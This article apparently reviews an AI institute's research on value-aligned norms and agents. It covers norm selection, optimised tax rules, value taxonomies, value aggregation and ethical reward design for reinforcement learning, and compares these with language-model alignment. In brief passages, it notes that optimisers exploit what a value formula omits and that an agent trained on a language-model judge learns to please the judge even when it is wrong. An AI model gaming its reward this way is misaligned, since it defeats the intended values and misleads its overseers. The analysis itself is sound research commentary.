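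They used the same game without taxes and sampled 10,000 games of ten rounds. In the simplest version, each player cooperates with some fixed probability. If both value equality, they are in equilibrium whenever their probabilities match, even if both always defect, because equality as defined here is met equally well whether both players are poor or both are rich. If one values equality and the other personal gain, both end up always defecting. The selfish player defects whatever the other does, and the egalitarian can keep the totals level only by doing the same. If both switched to always cooperating, the selfish player would be richer and equality would be unchanged, but either player who switched alone would do worse by their own value.

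The result changes when one player can react to the previous round, for example by copying the other's last move. Montes and Sierra found that if that player values equality, steady cooperation is an equilibrium, whichever of the two values the other player holds.

### Choosing norms from a list

Measuring norms individually does not settle which ones to adopt together. Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues took up this problem in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017), when Madrid's participation website held more than two thousand proposals from residents. In their method, the designer lists the candidate norms and marks pairs that are incompatible, pairs that are interchangeable, and pairs in which one norm is a narrower version of the other. A program then looks for the best set that contains none of these pairs. The problem is NP-hard, meaning no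 known method solves every large case quickly, so they translate it into a form that standard optimisation software accepts.

Their example is an airport border with five candidate norms: everyone may cross freely, everyone must register a passport, everyone must fill in a form, locals must fill in the form, and visitors must fill in the form. If every norm counts equally, four sets of two norms tie for best. One of them lets all passengers cross freely but requires locals to fill in a form. The program allows this contradiction because it relies on people to spot every conflict in advance, and the designers had marked free crossing as incompatible with the form for everyone but not with the form for locals. They corrected this in a later version of the example.

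The 2017 paper already counted the moral values that norms support as one reason to prefer one set of norms to another. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) focuses on these values. In its method, the designer ranks the values by importance and assigns a number to how strongly each norm supports each value. The program weighs this support against the cost of the norms and the number of proposals they represent.

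Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, criticised this scoring because the numbers are hard to set and a value supported by many norms can outscore a more important value supported by few. Suppose free movement counts 2 and safety counts 1. A passport check, a security check and a customs form together score 3 for safety, while free crossing scores 2 for free movement, so safety outscores free movement although the designer ranked it lower.

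Their replacement uses only rankings. It gives priority to norms that serve the most important value and, in effect, considers the other values only to break ties. If free movement ranks above safety, the method opens the border with no checks. This follows the designer's ranking, but the designer cannot specify that free movement matters only slightly more.

By 2023 the group was using numbers again, now derived from judgements about actions. For each value, the designer rates from −1 to 1 how praiseworthy it is to perform an action and how praiseworthy to skip it. An obligation supports the value by the first rating minus the second, divided by two, and a prohibition has the opposite effect. For example, when pedestrians find litter in their way, cleaning it up rates 0.8 for civility and leaving it rates 0. For timeliness, the ratings are −0.5 and 0.5. An obligation to clean up therefore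 supports civility by 0.4 and timeliness by −0.5. If civility counts double, the total is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. An obligation to clean up all litter in sight scores 0, and permission to kick it aside scores −1, so the program selects the obligation to clean up litter in the way.

The group also applied the method to 2017 survey answers from Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic. The values were religion and permissiveness, and the actions were divorce and adoption by same-sex couples. The program recommended permitting both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania.

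In this case, though, the values don't affect the result. The weight of religion is the share of respondents who call it important, and an action's rating under religion is those respondents' average opinion of it. For permissiveness, the weight is the share of the remaining respondents, and the rating is their average opinion. For adoption in Sweden, the sum is 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56, which is the average opinion of everyone surveyed. The recommendation therefore depends only on average opinion, and the calculation doesn't protect a minority from the majority's view.

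### Writing norms as conflicts occur

All these methods need a list of candidate norms. Javier Morales worked on programs, such as IRON, that write norms while a system is running. This was the subject of his 2015 doctoral thesis under Juan A. Rodríguez-Aguilar at the institute.

When cars collide at a simulated road junction, for example, such a program looks at the situation just before the collision and creates a norm forbidding one of the moves that led to it, such as driving on when another car is coming from the right. It then checks whether the norm is effective, meaning that cars that obey it avoid collisions, and necessary, meaning that cars that ignore it tend to crash. The program discards norms that fail these tests and merges similar ones into a more general norm. Testing whether a norm is necessary requires some cars to break it, which is harmless in a simulation but not on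 a road.

IRON produced more stable and more compact sets of norms than a comparison method called BASE, according to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026). A related approach is to write norms from records of past behaviour. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* that this problem is NP-complete, so an exact answer may take too long to compute when there are many records.

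A program like IRON doesn't need a list of norms or a ranking of values, but someone has to define what counts as a conflict. If only collisions count, it can keep a norm that makes cars on the side road wait indefinitely, because that norm prevents collisions. Fairness between the two roads would have to be part of the definition or be added at a later stage. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues borrowed some of their relations between norms from Morales's work, and the two methods would work well together, with one program proposing norms and another choosing among them by the values they support.

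### Searching for the best tax rates

Often the form of a norm is settled and only its numbers, such as tax rates, remain to be chosen. In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra introduced a method that searches for the best numbers. They developed it further in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (2022).

Their simulated society has 200 agents with random starting wealth, 10 of whom always try to evade tax. Four norms set the tax rate for each fifth of the population by wealth, the share of the tax fund each fifth gets back, the chance of catching an evader, and the fine. The fund grows by 5% before the agents get it back. Montes and Sierra measured equality by the Gini index, a standard measure of how unevenly wealth is spread. They defined fairness as punishing evaders, and measured it by the share of evaders who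 end up in the poorest fifth. Both scores run from −1 to 1 and depend only on the state after ten steps, averaged over 500 runs.

They used a genetic algorithm to find good rates. It starts with 100 random sets, combines the better ones to produce new sets, and repeats this for up to 500 generations.

The best norms for equality scored 0.95 on equality but −0.28 on fairness, and most of the evaders finished among the richest agents. The best norms for fairness scored 0.93 on fairness and 0.60 on equality. They took up to 72% from the wealthier groups, where uncaught evaders end up, and paid most of the fund to the middle. The poorest fifth received only 2% of it, which kept the evaders there poor. But that fifth contains 40 agents and there are only 10 evaders, so at least 30 honest agents were stuck there too, and their hardship does not affect the fairness score.

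Montes and Sierra then looked for compromises between equality and fairness. When they optimised a combined score that is high only if both values score well, the best norms scored 0.66 overall, with 0.71 for equality and 0.88 for fairness. When they instead maximised the lower of the two values' scores, both were 0.74. Riad, Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) extended this kind of search to several values at once and to agents that differ from one another.

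Montes and Sierra measured how much each norm contributed to a result using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. It averages how much the score changes when a norm is added, over every order in which the norms could be added. The norms raised equality by 0.61, from 0.34 with no norms in force. Tax collection accounted for 0.50 of that rise, while detection and fines hardly mattered. For fairness, detection, fines and the way money was paid back contributed about equally. However, the evaders in the model never change their behaviour, so fines can make them poorer but cannot deter them. In a society where people respond to penalties, the best rates and each norm's contribution could be quite different.

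### Who supplies the values

One objection to all this work is that the difficult moral decisions are made before the calculation. Sierra and colleagues made this criticism of Serramia's 2018 method, which takes as given how much each norm supports each value. Their own approach evaluates a norm by its results. This is an improvement because a designer can be wrong about what a norm will do, but someone still has to decide which results count as equality or fairness. Montes and Sierra say openly that their method gives the designer complete control over what the values mean.

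Every set of rules favours some values over others, whether or not anyone writes those values down. Once the definition of fairness is a formula, other people can see that it ignores the honest poor and propose a better one. A designer might also not have guessed the score of −0.28 from the tax rates. These are good reasons to use the methods to compare and criticise rules, but weaker reasons to adopt the top-scoring rules, because an optimiser exploits anything the formula leaves out, as the fairness search did. Montes and Sierra hoped that later work would derive such formulas automatically from an abstract value and its setting, but the builders of that software would still have to decide whose idea of fairness it should follow.

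## Representing, combining and learning human values

Two communities that discussed uHelp, the institute's mutual-aid app, with its developers defined fairness differently. For a group of single mothers, it meant that nobody could keep asking for help without ever offering any. Volunteers who supported older people rejected that rule, because the people they helped often asked and seldom volunteered. The volunteers wanted to divide the work evenly among themselves. Osman and d'Inverno (2024) use this case in *A Computational Framework for Human Values* to explain how software could store both meanings.

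### Value taxonomies

Their *value taxonomy* is a diagram that starts with an abstract value and branches into more specific ones. Under fairness, one branch leads to balanced give and take and another to a balanced division of labour. A branch becomes usable when it ends in a *property*, a statement that a computer can check against its records. For the division of labour, the property is that the distribution of tasks among volunteers differs from an even split by less than a set amount.

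Every entry can also have an importance, which in the uHelp example ranges from −1, for a value that people oppose, to 1. The importance of a general concept is the average of the importances directly below it, so fairness can never be more important than its most important part. A community adapts the taxonomy by changing the importances at the bottom. In the example, the older people's volunteers assign 0 to both versions of "give and take" and 0.9 to "even workload". The single mothers then like the idea of an even workload and adopt it too, assigning 0.8 to "give and take" and 0.7 to "even workload".

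Properties may also need to change with experience. The app might at first compare a member's requests with the number of times others chose that member to help. A member who often offers help but never gets picked would then lose the right to ask for it. Replacing this property with one that counts offers solves the problem.

To score a community, a program multiplies the importance of each property by how well the community satisfies it, adds up the results and divides by the number of properties. Suppose give and take has an importance of 1 and a satisfaction of 0.5, while even workload has an importance of 0.5 and a satisfaction of 0.9. The score is

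(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475

This number is hard to interpret because a community that perfectly satisfied both properties would score only 0.75. Dividing by the total importance, 1.5, would give 0.63 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

The printed definition of give and take has a more serious fault. It requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1, and satisfaction rises with the ratio, so a member who asked ten times and offered once would score well. The mothers wanted to prevent this behaviour. Inverting the ratio would correct the definition, but the error shows a risk in the method. Osman and d'Inverno expect the people affected to agree on the abstract concepts and engineers to write the properties, so the mothers could agree to "balanced give and take" and get a formula that rewards the opposite.

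In his conference talk *Machines that now what matters* (2025), Sierra said that communities should be in control of AI, but he left it to the designer to define what the values mean, as in his work with Montes. The two positions are compatible only if a community can check the designer's work. A taxonomy makes checking easier by placing each formula under the concept it should express, though someone still has to read the formula.

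### VALAWAI, the hospital and the firefighters

The institute's main attempt to build value-aware AI is VALAWAI, a project it coordinates with €3,926,432 from the EU, according to the European Innovation Council. The money came from a 2021 call for proposals. The project was still supporting the VALE workshop in August 2026. VALAWAI has five other partners. Sony Europe leads the work on social media, the Italian Institute of Technology and Ghent University work on social robots, Hospital del Mar's research institute works with IIIA on medical protocols, and Studio Stelluti publicises the results.

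The project aims to build a component with "the same function as human moral consciousness", according to *Value-aware AI for human moral decisions*, the European Commission's description of the project on CORDIS. The design draws on the global neuronal workspace, a theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once.

The results up to March 2025 are more modest. CORDIS's *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence* describes a proposed architecture, the first parts of a software toolbox and several ways of measuring value-awareness. In the social media work, researchers used the moral values people expressed to distinguish viewpoints on immigration more finely. In the robot work, researchers gave a talking robot live visual input through a language model and reported on six conversations with it, which is enough to show that the system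 runs but hardly enough to show whether it respects people's values.

The work with doctors at Hospital del Mar is also part of VALAWAI. It starts from four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting the patient's autonomy, and justice. The researchers want software that shows doctors how well an action or a whole treatment protocol serves each principle, so they have to define the principles through properties that a computer can check. Such properties are hard to find for a principle like autonomy. A program can confirm that a patient signed a consent form, but a signature is weak evidence that the patient understood the choice. To address this problem, the institute's researchers designed a user study, which they presented at the 2024 VALE workshop in *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*. By March 2025 the project had started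 collecting data and holding focus groups, but CORDIS lists no test of whether the software improves doctors' decisions.

In 2025 Osman, Rodríguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir published a paper on using simulation-based training to instil an organisation's values in its firefighters. As at the hospital, the organisation supplied the values, and the researchers worked out with its members what they meant in context. Because the learners are people, the software's task is to judge and teach behaviour rather than to act on the values itself. Firefighting is not one of VALAWAI's three applications, and the work probably belongs to Osman's Spanish-funded project on value-awareness engineering, which also helped pay for the taxonomy paper.

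### Combining the values of many people

A community that shares an app needs a shared taxonomy. Osman and d'Inverno leave open how its members should agree on one, but they point to a method that Roger Lera-Leri and others at the institute first published in 2022. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, including researchers from Delft and Valencia, develop it further in *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (2024).

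They define a value system by the values themselves, how a person ranks them, and how the person thinks each available action bears on each value. People can disagree about the last part even when they share a value, as when mourners in one culture show respect by wearing black and in another by wearing white. The method combines the rankings and the interpretations separately. In each case it looks for the consensus *x* closest to everyone's positions *x*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is the weight given to person or group *i*:

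distance = (sum of *w*ᵢ × |*x*ᵢ − *x*|^*p*)^(1/*p*)

The choice of *p* determines what "closest" means. Suppose three equally weighted groups rate the importance of a value at 0, 0 and 1.

| Choice of *p* | What the method minimises | Consensus | Idea of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total distance | 0 | Utilitarian: the least disagreement overall |
| 2 | Total squared distance | 1/3 | The average: every group pulls on the result |
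| ∞ | Largest single distance | 1/2 | Egalitarian: protect whoever is furthest away |

With *p* = 1, the majority gets exactly what it wants, because moving the consensus from 0 to 0.1 would bring it 0.1 closer to one group but 0.1 further from each of the other two. With *p* = ∞, the number of people on each side makes no difference. This protects minorities but also rewards exaggeration. If the third group's true rating were 0.8, reporting it honestly would give a consensus of 0.4, while claiming 1 would give 0.5, which is closer to what the group wants. With *p* = 1, the same exaggeration would not change the consensus.

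Lera-Leri and colleagues tested the method on two sets of real data. The first came from 2020, when 795 residents of the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân divided 100 points among six energy policies and gave their reasons. Other researchers had used these answers to estimate how each resident ranked five values. With *p* = 1, the utilitarian consensus, cost-effectiveness and protecting nature tied for first place. With *p* from 2 to 10, cost-effectiveness alone came first. With *p* = ∞, the egalitarian consensus, all five values tied, and every value was equally relevant to every policy. In a group this large and varied, someone holds nearly every extreme position, so the egalitarian consensus falls in the middle on everything and gives a council no guidance. The utilitarian consensus also failed to show which values were relevant to which policies, because no link between a value and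 a policy had majority support.

The second test used survey data from 34 European countries on religion and permissiveness. When larger countries counted for more, permissiveness outweighed religion by 0.556 to 0.444 with *p* = 1. Religion outweighed permissiveness with *p* = 3, and did so by 0.58 to 0.42 with *p* = ∞. The figure of 0.58 is the midpoint between the weights of religion in just two countries, Georgia (0.94) and the Czech Republic (0.22). Views in the other 32 countries could change considerably without affecting it. Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to compare the results for different values of *p* before choosing one. This is sensible, but it also lets an official choose the idea of fairness that produces the answer they prefer.

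A single consensus may also be the wrong goal. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) criticises the method because people cannot reject its result or form several agreements. This would be a loss for uHelp, because the mothers and the older people's volunteers had good reasons for their different definitions and did not need to merge them.

### Ethical embedding

Once a group has settled its values, an agent still has to act on them. Many agents learn by *reinforcement learning*, using trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as they can. An agent rewarded only for its task will ignore everything else. In *ethical embedding*, the designer sets the rewards so that the agent collects the most reward by behaving ethically.

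The designer writes two kinds of reward, one for the agent's own task and one for ethical conduct, and combines them:

total reward = individual reward + *w* × ethical reward

The difficulty is finding a large enough weight *w*. In an example with invented numbers, a delivery robot can push through a crowd, which earns 10 for speed and −5 for ethics, or go around it, which earns 7 and 0. Pushing through is worth 10 − 5*w* in total and going around is worth 7, so the robot learns to go around only if *w* is greater than 0.6.

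When there are thousands of possible behaviours, a designer cannot find the right weight for the ethical rewards by inspection. Rodríguez Soto, López Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, introduced an algorithm to find it. The algorithm identifies the behaviours that are best for at least one weight and picks the most ethical of them, settling ties by the agent's own reward. It then calculates how large the weight must be for that behaviour to earn more combined reward than any other. Any agent that learns the best behaviour for these combined rewards is guaranteed to behave as ethically as the ethical rewards allow.

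The guarantee holds only if fully ethical behaviour is possible in the environment and the algorithm has a model of that environment that is accurate and small enough to analyse. The agent must also learn the best behaviour, which trial and error may not achieve in a limited time. Most importantly, the ethical rewards must be right. If they penalise collisions but not frightening people, a robot that frightens people can still meet the guarantee.

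The situations an agent may face also affect the weight. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applies the method to a simulated dilemma about pushing and rescuing people. A weight of 0.53 was enough if the agent always began in the same place, but a weight of 3.56 was needed to ensure ethical behaviour from every possible situation. A designer who overlooks some situations could therefore set the weight far too low. The method also combines penalties for wrongs and rewards for good deeds into one ethical score, so an agent may do a small wrong to achieve a larger good. Some moral theories allow this and others forbid it, so the designer's choice of numbers favours some theories over others.

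The group has since extended the method to settings where several agents learn at once and each one's best behaviour depends on what the others do. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Multi-Agent Environments* (2023), Rodríguez Soto, López Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar identified a family of such settings in which the guarantee still holds. They tested the method on a version of the Gathering Game, a simulated world where agents collect food, and the agents learned to compensate for inequalities between them. In *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2025), Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues adapted the method to deep learning, which uses neural networks to handle larger problems. Their version is approximate, so it offers less certainty.

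*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) deals with several values ranked by importance. If safety ranks above comfort, its weight must be large enough that no gain in comfort can make up for an avoidable loss of safety. In simulation, a self-driving car learns to respect safety, comfort and achievement (the car's own objective), and it drives differently when the ranking changes. All these experiments took place in simulated worlds whose rules the researchers wrote.

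Using a separate reward for ethics is common. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a review of the field, recommends that researchers treat the usefulness of such techniques as established and focus on how to represent ethics in the rewards. The institute's guarantee is more reliable than guessing how much weight to give the ethical reward, but it doesn't solve the less understood problem of how to represent ethics in that reward.

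In his 2025 talk, Sierra said that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of a fully autonomous system. This is consistent with ethical embedding, whose guarantee applies only when the designer controls the agent's rewards. The designer of an online market doesn't control the rewards of a stranger's agent that joins it. For such cases Sierra prefers shared rules with penalties and incentives. His model is a community of farmers in the Horta, the irrigated land around Valencia, who have shared water under written rules since 1435 and rarely need to punish anyone. However, their system of turns makes cheating easy to see, and software agents may be much harder to watch.

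### Comparison with the alignment of language models

Companies that build language models mostly use other methods. In training from *human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that this second model scores highly. Companies also write *principles* in ordinary language and have a model judge answers against them, which reduces the need for human ratings. They often combine the two methods.

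The methods differ most in who states the values. In the institute's approach, a designer or community has to define each value before training. With human feedback, the values are implicit in thousands of judgements, and researchers have to recover them afterwards. *Value Imprint* (2024) presents a technique for auditing feedback data for these values, using a list drawn from the philosophical literature. Written principles are closer to the institute's approach because people can read and criticise them. But the company developing the model usually writes them, and the meaning of a word like "fair" depends on how the model interprets it.

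Training on human feedback also combines people's values, but without anyone choosing how. Suppose two thirds of raters prefer answer A and one third prefer answer B. The second model gives A the higher score, and a language model that only maximises the score will always answer A. The minority has no effect on the result, as with *p* = 1 in Lera-Leri's method, but in that method an official has to choose *p* and can be asked to justify it.

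Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues at the institute argued in 2022 that learning ethics from observed behaviour assumes that the people observed behave ethically. They also proved a theorem that gives the exact conditions for an agent to behave well. No comparable theorem exists for large language models, so developers rely on tests and monitoring. *D2VBench* (2026), for example, tests models on everyday dilemmas using 158 values defined by experts. A good score is evidence about cases like those in the test, but a model may behave differently in others.

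The best argument for the companies' methods is that they work in settings nobody has described in advance. A language model can discuss what fairness requires in a divorce, a football team or a hospital ward without a list of states or a formula for any of them. *Values in the Wild* (2025) identified 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude expressed in real conversations. These included counterparts to every value in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, on which Osman and d'Inverno base their taxonomy. Writing and maintaining properties for thousands of values would be impractical.

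Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, argue that a general-purpose model cannot be completely aligned because nobody can list all its uses and outputs. Tests of a language model will therefore always miss some cases, and ethical embedding cannot even begin without a model of the situations the agent may face. For now, the institute's methods suit narrow systems with clear rules, such as a traffic controller or a volunteer app, where a guarantee is worth the effort of defining everything, but they offer no practical way to align a general chatbot.

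VALAWAI's founders avoided the companies' approach for a different reason. The project's report calls alignment with curated data insufficient, and Steels, who works on the project, told DeepSync's *Conscious Machines?* that generative AI "doesn't grasp meaning". Language models can still apply value words to unfamiliar cases, which fixed formulas cannot, and the project has used this ability. Researchers at Ghent and the Italian Institute of Technology have studied how well language models align with social values, and a Ghent team has tried using image-processing models to detect values, according to CORDIS. At the institute, Freitas dos Santos's work on detecting norm violations also uses language models.

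These studies suggest a way to combine the two approaches. A language model could judge whether a comment is insulting or a patient has understood a choice, and the institute's methods could use that judgement as a property or an ethical reward. This would extend the methods to values that no simple formula captures. But an agent trained on such rewards would learn to act in ways the language model rates highly, even when the model is wrong, and the theorem would guarantee only that the agent did this as well as possible.
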